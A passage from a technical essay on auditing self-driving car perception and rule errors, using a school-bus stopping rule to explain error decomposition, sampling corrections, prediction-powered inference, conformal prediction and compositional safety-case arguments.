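4. An action panel receives the true facts, including any that *R* doesn't mention, such as a child in the road. Its members decide whether stopping, going or both would have been acceptable, by the standard that traffic must not hit children. They don't see *R* or what the car did.
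5. The auditors take *p̂* and the car's action *a* from its log, and work out *R*(*p*) and *R*(*p̂*).

The panels are separate because people who know the rule may report the facts differently, as the dress-code annotators did, and people who know what *R* requires may simply repeat it.

Comparing *p̂* with *p* gives the perception error rate. Comparing *R*(*p*) with the action panel's answer gives the specification error rate, and comparing *a* with *R*(*p̂*) gives the application error rate. If members of the fact panel still disagree after seeing all the evidence, the auditors exclude the case from the perception and specification counts and report the share of such indeterminate cases separately.

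Six invented moments show how this works.

| Moment | True facts *p* | Estimates *p̂* | *R*(*p*) | Acceptable action | Car's action | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Stop | Stop | Stopped | No error |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Stop | Stop | Drove on | Perception error |
| C | (1, 0), child crossing | (1, 0) | May go | Stop | Drove on | Specification error |
| D | (1, 0), child crossing | (1, 1) | May go | Stop | Stopped | Perception and specification errors |
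| E | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Stop | Stop | Drove on | Application error |
| F | Panel split over a half-failed lamp | (1, 1) | None | Stop | Stopped | Indeterminate |

A tester who compared only the car's action with the acceptable action would count B, C and E as failures but couldn't tell them apart, and would miss D.

### From sampled moments to rates

Suppose the list contains 10,000 encounters. The software's estimates stayed constant in 9,000 of them and changed back and forth in the other 1,000. The auditors sample 300 from each group, so each sampled encounter represents 30 encounters if its estimates stayed constant and about 3.3 if they changed.

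| Finding | Constant estimates (300 sampled) | Changing estimates (300 sampled) | Estimated total | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 6 | 60 | 180 + 200 = 380 | 3.8% |
| Specification error | 9 | 15 | 270 + 50 = 320 | 3.2% |
| Application error | 1 | 3 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 0.4% |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 30 | 90 + 100 = 190 | 1.9% |

Without the weights, the auditors would count 66 perception errors in 600 moments, or 11%, because they took extra samples where the software was unsure. They still had to sample the constant group, which contains nearly half of the perception errors, including every bus that the software never detected. The totals are rough because each sampled moment in that group adds 30 encounters. A real audit would include confidence limits.

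With these numbers, a perfect classifier would still leave *R* giving the wrong verdict in 320 encounters.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling of this kind to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a model's risk score. The calculation then divides by that chance, so sampling risky items more often doesn't inflate the estimate. For three policies, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times, so reviewers spend less time on harmless posts.

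O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried to separate model errors from unclear policy at Reddit, where both work. They gave an auditing language model the written rules and a proposed moderation decision, and asked whether the rules could support that decision and whether they could support the opposite one. In a sample with many contested posts, the moderation model had disagreed with human moderators 6,760 times. The auditing model judged the moderation model's decision unsupportable under the rules in only 19.4% of these cases.

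The rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.3% of a random sample and 24.9% of the contested one, so auditing only contested posts would overstate how unclear the policy is. Some of this ambiguity came from giving the auditing model incomplete rules. For 37,286 decisions on one large forum, the ambiguous share fell from 18.2% when the model had only the rule titles to 7.4% when it had the full text with exceptions and examples.

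These ambiguity figures probably include some decisions that were simply wrong. If a decision is wrong, the rules support the opposite one, and the ambiguity check was positive for 86% to 91% of the decisions that the auditing model found unsupportable. Such decisions made up about 8% of the random sample, so they could account for roughly 7 of its 18 percentage points of ambiguity. The method also has no equivalent of an action panel, so it can't detect a rule that is clear but wrong.

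### Correcting a classifier's count

Panels are slow, so a company may prefer to count something across all its drives with a classifier and then correct the count. The bus-lamp classifier described earlier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. If 1% of buses have active signals, it labels 293 of every 10,000 buses as active, or 2.93%, almost three times the true share.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. If *t* is the true share and *m* the measured one, then *m* combines the real positives that the classifier catches with its false alarms:

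*m* = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (*m* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the buses, this is (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0093 / 0.93, which is the correct 1%.

The result depends heavily on how well the testers know the sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity comes from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If a second had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about −1%,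 which is impossible.

The two rates must also hold where the company uses them. A classifier tested in Arizona may be less sensitive in snow, and the formula would then undercount active buses in Minnesota. The formula gives no estimate if the classifier is as likely to label an inactive bus "active" as an active one, because the denominator is then zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a language model checked AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch, so there was no signal to correct. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about how common failures are. This is right if the checker never recognises certain kinds of failure, because its average sensitivity doesn't apply to those. But it is too strong if every failure has a one-in-five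 chance of detection, since 50 failures would then almost certainly produce a flag.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a machine's labels for a large set of cases, then use a small set that people have also labelled to measure how far the machine's average is off. For a simple average, the calculation is:

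estimate = machine's average on the large set − (machine's average − human average on the small set)

Suppose a language model reviews video for perception errors and flags 5.0% of 10,000 encounters that no person has checked. People then check another 500, chosen at random. The model flags 26 of these (5.2%), but the people find 20 errors (4.0%). The model overcounts by 1.2 percentage points, so the estimated perception error rate is 5.0 − 1.2, or 3.8%.

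The human labels alone would have given 4.0%, with a 95% margin of about 1.7 points either way. If the model and the people disagreed on ten of the 500 encounters, the combined estimate has a margin of about 1.3 points. To get the same precision without the model, people would have had to check about 860 encounters.

The method works with any model, but the cases that people check must come from the same population as the rest. A bad model won't bias the estimate, but it can make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) saves more labour by sending people the cases where the models' predictions are least certain, then reweighting the results.

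*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, if people label a random subset of the same data. The Rogan-Gladen correction is still useful when the only human labels come from another dataset with a different share of positives, as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets.

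Both methods assume the human labels are correct, which becomes a problem as classifiers improve. If a classifier is wrong about 1% of encounters and the fact panel is wrong about a different 1%, they disagree on 2%, and half of the apparent perception errors are really the panel's mistakes. The problem is worse for rare events. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

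A natural remedy is to have new people recheck every disagreement and some of the agreements. Rechecking the disagreements removes the panel's mistakes from the count, but the agreements are needed to find cases in which the panel and the classifier made the same mistake.

### Checking only what someone has flagged

Appeals and alerts are easier to audit than random samples, but they can give very different results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives 59% for the disputes in which this independent body reviewed the content. Neither figure is the error rate of moderation as a whole, because users mostly challenge decisions they think are wrong.

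The 59% covers only the 2,907 disputes in which the body reviewed the content, where it overturned 1,714 decisions. In another 7,378, the user won by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Across all the disputes the body decided, the platforms' error rate could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every default, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

In medical research, verification bias is the distortion that arises when a test's result affects who gets the gold-standard check. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

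| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But most people with normal scans had no biopsy. Scaling each group up to its full size, as in the bus audit, lowers the sensitivity to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

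This correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. It also depends heavily on the few cancers found among people with normal scans. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. A car company that reviews only the clips in which its software registered an active school bus has no equivalent of these biopsies, so it will never find a bus the software missed.

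### Averages that hide bad rules

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why auditors should report results for each rule. It presents a model trained to detect safety violations in an underground mine. The model looks at three video frames and outputs the number of the regulation that someone is breaking, from a list of 35, or reports no violation. The researchers tested it on 862 clips.

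| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 732 clips with a violation | 547 | 185 |
| 130 clips without one | 55 | 75 |

The overall sensitivity was 75%, but the misses were concentrated in regulations that have weak visual cues or depend on fine details of posture or on complex context. If every regulation had the same number of clips, an overall sensitivity of 75% could come from 25 regulations at 95% and ten at 25%. The test averaged only about 21 violations per regulation, so a mine that wanted a reliable figure for each regulation would need more clips, especially for the regulations with low sensitivity.

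The mix of clips also makes the system look better. About 88% of its alerts in the test were correct, but 85% of the clips showed violations. It wrongly flagged 58% of the clips without violations, which would overwhelm the inspectors with false alarms if ordinary footage were similar. The harmless test clips were probably harder to classify than ordinary footage, since Wu and colleagues report only seven incorrect identifications in a four-month trial after further training.

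In that trial, Wu and colleagues counted 96 confirmed violations. The system found 89 of them and the mine's inspectors found 32, with 25 in common, so the system caught 78% of what the inspectors found. The count omits violations that neither found, which are likely to involve the same weak visual cues. The system correctly identified all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 missing helmets, but made mistakes about handrails and railings far from the camera.

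These figures also don't separate the two kinds of error. The model outputs a regulation's number directly from images, so when it misses someone who isn't holding a handrail, there is no *p̂* to show whether it detected the stairs. Inspectors labelled the clips by the regulations as written, so the test can't reveal an unsafe regulation.

An average can also obscure specification errors. *R* gave the wrong verdict in 3.2% of the invented bus encounters, but if all 320 wrong verdicts came from 400 encounters in which the lamps had just gone off, *R* is wrong 80% of the time in that situation. The auditors should therefore group the results by situation as well as by rule.

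### Right verdicts from wrong concepts

A system can also pass every test of its actions while its estimates are wrong, as with the reasoning shortcut that let a car classify pedestrians as red lights. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, shows how to count the possible shortcuts for a given rule.

Suppose developers train a model on video labelled only "stop" or "go", so it must work out the two predicates "there is a school bus ahead" and "red lamps are flashing ahead" itself. The rule is to stop when both are true. The model could learn the following.

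| True facts | Right verdict | Model's estimates | Verdict on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, lamps flashing (1, 1) | Stop | (1, 1) | Stop |
| Bus, lamps off (1, 0) | Go | (0, 0) | Go |
| No bus, lamps flashing (0, 1) | Go | (0, 1) | Go |
| No bus, no lamps (0, 0) | Go | (0, 0) | Go |

All four verdicts are right, but the model has learned to report no bus whenever the lamps are off. If the developers later add a rule to pass parked school buses at walking pace, the car will pass them at full speed.

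The model must map (1, 1) to itself to get "stop" right, but it can map each of the other three situations to any pair that means "go". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every verdict right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More video of the same four situations wouldn't rule out any of them. Shortcuts can occur even with noiseless data and a correct rule, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025).

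Training on the walking-pace rule at the same time would cut the possibilities from 27 to four, because the model would then have to distinguish a bus with its lamps off from an empty road. A separate network for each predicate would remove all the shortcuts in this example, as long as the training data covers all four situations. If every training clip shows a school bus, though, the bus network could still classify a fire engine as a school bus.

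Concept-level labels give the true value of each predicate, not just the right action, so they address the problem directly. In an audit, the fact panel's record exposes the shortcut once the sample includes a parked bus. In training, the labels push the model towards the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Trained on actions alone, their model had an F1 score of 71.4% for actions but only 39.4% for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%, so a team that compared only action scores would have chosen the version with the lower concept score.

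The labels themselves have to be right. In many scenes where the correct action included turning left, annotators had marked the concepts that justify the turn as absent, and the model learned to do the same.

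## Bounding the harm that classifier errors can cause

An audit can estimate how often a car misreads a school bus and how often *R* gives the wrong verdict. A short inequality relates these two error rates to the probability that a child gets hurt, and it holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent.

### The central inequality

Suppose two cars approach the same school bus in the same conditions. The real car acts on its estimates, while the reference car has every true value and always does what *R*(*p*) requires. For this comparison, the rule must specify one action in every situation, so *R* here means "stop if there is a school bus ahead and its signals are active, and otherwise drive on". If *R* only permitted driving on, a needless stop in fast traffic would not violate it.

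While the real car takes the same actions as the reference car, the two drives are identical. So if the real car harms someone, either the reference car would have done so too, or the real car departed from the true-fact verdict at some point. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the car always follows *R*(*p*)) + P(the car ever departs from *R*(*p*))

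The two probabilities on the right are the specification risk and the departure risk. A departure requires a perception error that changes the verdict (*R*(*p̂*) ≠ *R*(*p*)) or an application error (*a* ≠ *R*(*p̂*)). The departure risk is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of those two events.

Passing a bus takes hundreds of decisions, and each one affects the next, so both risks must cover the whole encounter rather than a single decision. The inequality still holds if the two drives stay identical until the first departure. This requires both cars to start in the same state and face the same chance events, and other road users to respond only to what the car does, not to what it has estimated. If the car shows its estimates on an outside screen, the display must count as part of its action. Anything may happen after the first departure, so the inequality counts any drive with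 a departure as harmful.

Suppose that obeying *R* perfectly leads to harm in 1 encounter in 100,000, that perception errors change the verdict in 3% of encounters, and that application errors occur in 0.1%. The probability of harm is then at most 3.101%. A perfect classifier and perfect planning software would reduce the limit to 1 in 100,000, and only a better rule could reduce it further.

The limit of 3.101% is probably far too high, because most missed stops hurt nobody. According to *PEM* (2023), a perception error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but still brakes.

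A tighter version multiplies the departure risk by the probability that a drive with a departure ends in harm. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the limit in the example falls to about 4 in 100,000. The probability needs its own evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest inserting misperceptions into simulated drives and counting the crashes. In their case study, they cautiously assume that every hazardous misperception causes a crash.

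### How errors pass through "and", "or" and "not"

The departure risk depends on how the rule combines its predicates. Let *A* and *B* be two predicates, each with a miss rate (how often the classifier outputs no when the correct answer is yes) and a false-alarm rate (how often it outputs yes when the correct answer is no).

| Expression | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| not *A* | False-alarm rate of *A* | Miss rate of *A* |
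| *A* and *B* | At most the sum of the two miss rates | At most the larger false-alarm rate |
| *A* or *B* | At most the larger miss rate | At most the sum of the two false-alarm rates |

*R* joins its predicates with "and", so missing either the bus or its signals is enough to keep the rule from applying. If the classifier misses 1% of school buses and 2% of active signals, the car fails to register at most 3% of the buses it should stop for, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. If every missed bus also has missed signals, it is 2%. Assuming independence lowers the limit by only 0.02 percentage points, so a safety case has little reason to assume it.

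The rates have to come from the situation being analyzed. The 2% must be the miss rate for signals on stopped school buses, not for flashing lamps in general.

Each exception in a rule adds its own error rate to the limit on missed stops. Suppose the developers let the car pass when a police officer waves it through, so the rule becomes "bus, and active signals, and not an officer waving". If the classifier wrongly reports such an officer at 0.5% of the buses, the limit rises from 3% to 3.5%. A rule that joined 20 predicates with "and", each with a miss rate of 1%, could miss up to 20% of the cases it was written for.

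Independence matters much more when several errors have to happen together. Suppose the car stops if either its camera detects the lamps or it receives a radio message from the bus, and the camera fails in 1% of encounters and the radio in 2%. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in 0.02% of encounters. Without that assumption, the rate of joint failure could be as high as 1%, or 50 times as high.

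### Errors that last

The same problem arises when a car classifies the same object repeatedly. Suppose a car misses a bus only if its classifier fails on ten frames in a row, and the classifier fails on 10% of frames. If the failures are independent, the car misses one bus in ten billion. If a persistent cause such as mud on the lens makes all ten frames fail together, the car misses one bus in ten. A test on separate images would measure the same 10% failure rate in both cases.

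Real cameras will often fall in between. If each failed frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another failed frame, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%, which is much closer to one in ten than to one in ten billion.

Whether errors are plausibly independent depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues consider a car that puts an oncoming vehicle in the wrong place in several frames, misjudges its speed, and so turns left. They treat the position errors as independent if rain causes them, but not if the vehicle's reflective surface does, because the reflections continue from frame to frame.

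Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of lasting errors in a simulator. They made a car lose sight of the vehicle ahead at random, and varied the share of time it was lost and the average length of the gaps in detection. Detecting the vehicle more often helped prevent collisions only until it was detected about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps mattered far more. Even a car that rarely detected the vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

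Short gaps were not harmless in every test, though. In another scenario, the software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the person as a new object. When the chance of this approached 50%, the software couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and the car didn't brake, much as in the Tempe crash.

For a car that must *stay* stopped, independent errors can be worse than lasting ones. Suppose the car checks a bus's lamps ten times a second for a minute, misses them in one frame in 1,000, and drives off after a single miss. If the misses are independent, it drives off too early at about 45% of buses. If it instead misses the lamps in every frame at some buses and in none at the others, it drives off too early at only 0.1%. Adding the miss probabilities for all 600 frames gives an upper limit of 60%, which holds in either case but is too high to be useful. Testers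 can avoid the problem by treating each encounter as one trial and recording whether the car's behavior deviated from the verdict at any point.

### How many trials a limit needs

The true error rate may be higher than the observed rate, because the testers may have been lucky. The bus-lamp classifier described earlier missed 10 of 200 active signals, or 5%. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a count. It excludes a rate only if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would have been very unlikely at that rate. Here, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues chose this method in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) because its intervals contain the true rate with at least the stated probability.

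A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the "rule of three". To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 46,000 for 99%. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials for 95% confidence.

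Drug safety staff use the same rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. As in the bus audit, the list of encounters for cars must not come from the cars' own logs.

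The trials also have to be independent. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images in a driving simulator, but these came from only 500 approaches to a stationary Toyota Prius. If a detector had recognised the Prius in every image, counting images as independent trials would give a limit of about 1 miss in 60,000 images, while counting approaches would give a limit of 0.6% on the share of approaches that contain a miss.

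Ignoring sampling error can make the safety calculation wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues divided the car's approach into stretches of road, calculated a detection rate for each, and used these rates to predict how often an emergency braking system would prevent a collision. They ran the system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 of them. Predictions that used only the measured detection rates never included the true rate of safe runs. When the researchers used Clopper-Pearson intervals and widened them to allow for changes within each stretch, the predicted range included the true rate for every stretch length they tried.

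If the limits on specification risk and departure risk each hold with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. To be 95% confident in the sum, a company could establish each limit with 97.5% confidence, which would raise the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 37,000.

### Conformal prediction

Many perception errors are matters of degree, such as misjudging the distance to a bus by two metres. For these, a perception contract needs a bound that the error will rarely exceed. Conformal prediction can supply one without assuming a shape for the error distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) credits Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering the method in the 1990s.

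1. Record 99 drives for which the true distances are known.
2. For each drive, note the largest error the software made at any moment.
3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest. Say it is 1.8 metres.
4. On a new drive, the error will stay within 1.8 metres throughout with a probability of at least 95%.

This works because the new drive's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The argument relies on the drives being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Successive moments in one drive usually aren't exchangeable, but whole drives may be.

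Treating each drive as one sample also requires less data. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain that the common alternative sets a separate limit for each time step and adds up the chances of failure. For 90 steps and 95% confidence overall, each step's limit may fail in only one of every 1,800 drives, so this method needs at least 1,799 recorded drives to give any finite limit. Using whole drives as samples requires only 19, although the resulting limit may be very loose.

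The 95% is an average over all drives. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which treats all the errors in a run as one sample, notes that its guarantee does not apply to a particular state or path. If a tenth of drives take place in fog, the limit could hold on 99% of clear drives but only 59% of foggy ones, and still hold on 95% overall.

Geng and colleagues address part of this problem with error limits that depend on the car's state. They divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own limit and a share of the total 5% chance of failure. They then calculate every position the car could reach while its errors stay within the limits. The car can leave this set only after an error exceeds its limit, so the chance of leaving is at most 5%. The central inequality uses the same reasoning about a first departure.

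In a simulation of a small car climbing a hill, with a blurred camera image, dividing the states into seven regions made the calculated set about 21% smaller than the set from the best competing method, which varied the error limit over time. The error limits held on 95.2% of test runs, compared with 94.2% for the competing method. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the set was larger than the competing method's, so the benefit depends on dividing the states finely enough.

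For a yes-or-no predicate, conformal prediction produces a set that may contain "active", "not active" or both. A cautious car would stay stopped whenever the set includes "active". *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on a simulated robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. The robot could take an action only if that action was acceptable in every state in the predicted set. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or more reduced failures, but the larger sets often left the robot with no permitted action.

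### When conditions change

All these limits assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of buses in clear weather and 20% in snow. If 2% of the test encounters involve snow, its overall miss rate is about 1.4%. In a city where 10% of encounters involve snow, the same classifier would miss 2.9%.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* how badly a guarantee can fail when conditions change. They calculated that a simulated vehicle would reach its destination at least 58% of the time, and in the original conditions it always did. When they added a constant bias to its estimate of the destination's location, its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, depending on the size of the bias. The calculation was still correct for the original conditions but did not apply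 to the vehicle with the added bias.

The researchers also built a check that compares new data with the ranges the guarantee is based on. It gave a score of zero in all ten biased environments and between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged ones. They left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't establish whether these fell outside the guarantee. The check reports the median over all states, so it could miss a change that affects only a few states, such as a low sun behind the bus.

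Statisticians can correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* does this by giving more weight to test cases that are more common in the new conditions. In the snow example, each snowy encounter would count five times as much as before. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and it can't help if the tests included no snow.

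Statisticians call it concept shift when the right answer for the same input changes. A state might change what a lamp pattern on a bus means, for instance. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, separate the effects of the two kinds of shift on the gap between promised and actual coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that this gap is small if the data depart only mildly from exchangeability, but a company still has to show that its own data meet that condition.

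If the change is unknown and could be of any size, only much weaker guarantees are possible. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that adjust as data arrive and guarantee the right coverage only on average over the whole stream. A car could meet such a guarantee over a month even if its estimates were very poor for one afternoon.

A developer can also cause the shift. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their classifier on images from random positions on the taxiway, but a robot that follows safety restrictions visits different positions. They acknowledge that, because of this difference, they have not proved their intended guarantee. Changing *R* can cause the same kind of shift because the car then stops in different places.

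### What can limit the specification risk?

No amount of classifier test data can bound the specification risk, because the data compare *p̂* with *p*, while the specification risk concerns a car for which the two are always equal. If a developer replaced *R* with "never stop", the confusion matrix for a fixed set of test clips would stay the same.

Hazard analysis, the systematic listing of ways harm could arise, is one source of evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a federal list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. They would use the other 0.6% as the basis for a limit on perception hazards that the analysis missed. The same method could apply to rules, but it assumes that driverless cars crash in the same ways as human drivers, and it ignores unreported crashes. It also shows only that the developers considered a scenario, not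 that their rule handles it safely.

Expert review can bound the rate of wrong verdicts if the experts judge a random sample. If an action panel reviews the true facts of 300 randomly chosen encounters and finds *R*'s verdict acceptable throughout each one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, with 95% confidence, on the share of encounters with a wrong verdict. This bound relies on the panel's judgment, since experts who all overlook the same danger will report no errors.

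Giving the rule true facts in simulation tests it more directly. When Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road, their simulated car failed even with perfect information about the pedestrian's position. Making the position less accurate hardly changed the results, so they attributed the failure to the driving policy. Safe results need more careful interpretation. Miao and colleagues' 54 safe runs with true values would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, even if the runs had been a random sample of real driving.

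Developers can calculate a limit instead of sampling if they have a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves. Scarbro and colleagues prove one for a system with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. If the rule permits only actions whose calculated risk is at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Over 30 steps, this limit is about 3% when λ is 0.1% and about 96% when λ is 10%, the strictest setting in their experiments.

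Simulations and calculations are both limited to what their models include. If every simulated bus driver keeps the lamps on until the children are safe, *R* will look safe no matter how many times the simulation runs.

Incidents on real roads can show what the model left out, and the rate at which new kinds appear gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose a company finds that *R* gave the wrong verdict on the true facts in 200 of a million encounters, and sorts these cases by cause. Six causes appear only once. I. J. Good used an idea from Alan Turing to develop a formula that estimates the chance that the next case will have a new cause, which here is 6/200, or 3%. Unseen causes would then produce about six wrong verdicts per million encounters.

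This is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, and it counts only cases that somebody notices. It also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, so the company would have to restart the count after a release like Waymo's in August 2025.

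## The argument from tested parts, premise by premise

A company that has measured its classifier's errors and reviewed its rules still has to turn those results into a claim about the whole car. One way is a compositional argument, which derives a claim about the whole system from claims about its parts. For the school-bus rule *R*, the argument has five premises.

1. The rule is safe on true facts. A car that always does what *R*(*p*) requires poses no unreasonable risk to children near a school bus.
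2. The classifier stays within stated error limits. For example, it always recognises an active school bus once the car is within 70 metres.
3. The rest of the system tolerates any errors within those limits. A car that first recognises the bus at 70 metres can still stop in time.
4. The test conditions match the conditions of use, including the weather, the light and the mix of buses.
5. The list of hazards is complete, so the analysis has not missed an important way of hurting a child near a bus.

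The conclusion is that the car is acceptably safe around school buses.

Developers like this kind of argument because they can replace one part without starting again. After retraining a classifier, they repeat the classifier's tests and keep the analysis of the brakes. But the conclusion needs all five premises. A company that is 95% confident in each one can count on only 75% confidence in all five together, unless it knows how its doubts are related.

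### From missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues designed a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception) to connect a detector's error rates with a car's crash rate. Its basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern, developers multiply three numbers:

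probability of a crash ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often one of the dangerous sequences occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often that combination ends in a crash. Developers multiply these three quantities for each pattern, then add up the products and a residual term for crashes that no pattern covers. They also need evidence that, in each situation, no other sequence of misperceptions could cause a crash.

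The researchers worked through one pattern, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The moving car's detector uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and processes ten frames a second.

1. In the worst case, an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, makes a collision unavoidable.
2. The tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames.
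3. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, it is about 1 in 10,000.
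5. The researchers assumed that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection, once every 500 metres, and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash.

The product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second. An hour of driving contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the limit is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours, which is too high for any company to justify putting the car on the road.

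The true crash rate may be much lower, because the limit depends heavily on a small sample. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the misperception rate, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. The limit for crowded scenes is high only because the test set contained so few of them. If more data lowered it to 6.7%, the limit for ordinary scenes, the overall limit would fall by almost 90%. The template is useful here because it shows the developers which data to collect next.

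The limit could also be too low. Salay and colleagues concede that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If it misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, a dangerous sequence occurs in at least 0.1% of approaches, ten times the calculated rate. They propose a separate formula for unusual cars, but using it requires working out which cars are unusual to the detector. Counting each approach as one trial avoids assuming that frames are independent, but by the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a dangerous sequence.

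### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the world *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of outputs the perception system may produce. It makes no assumption about how errors are related. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions.

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real perception system's output is in *M*(*x*).
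- Correctness: the whole system meets its safety requirement whenever perception produces outputs that *M* allows, whichever ones they are.

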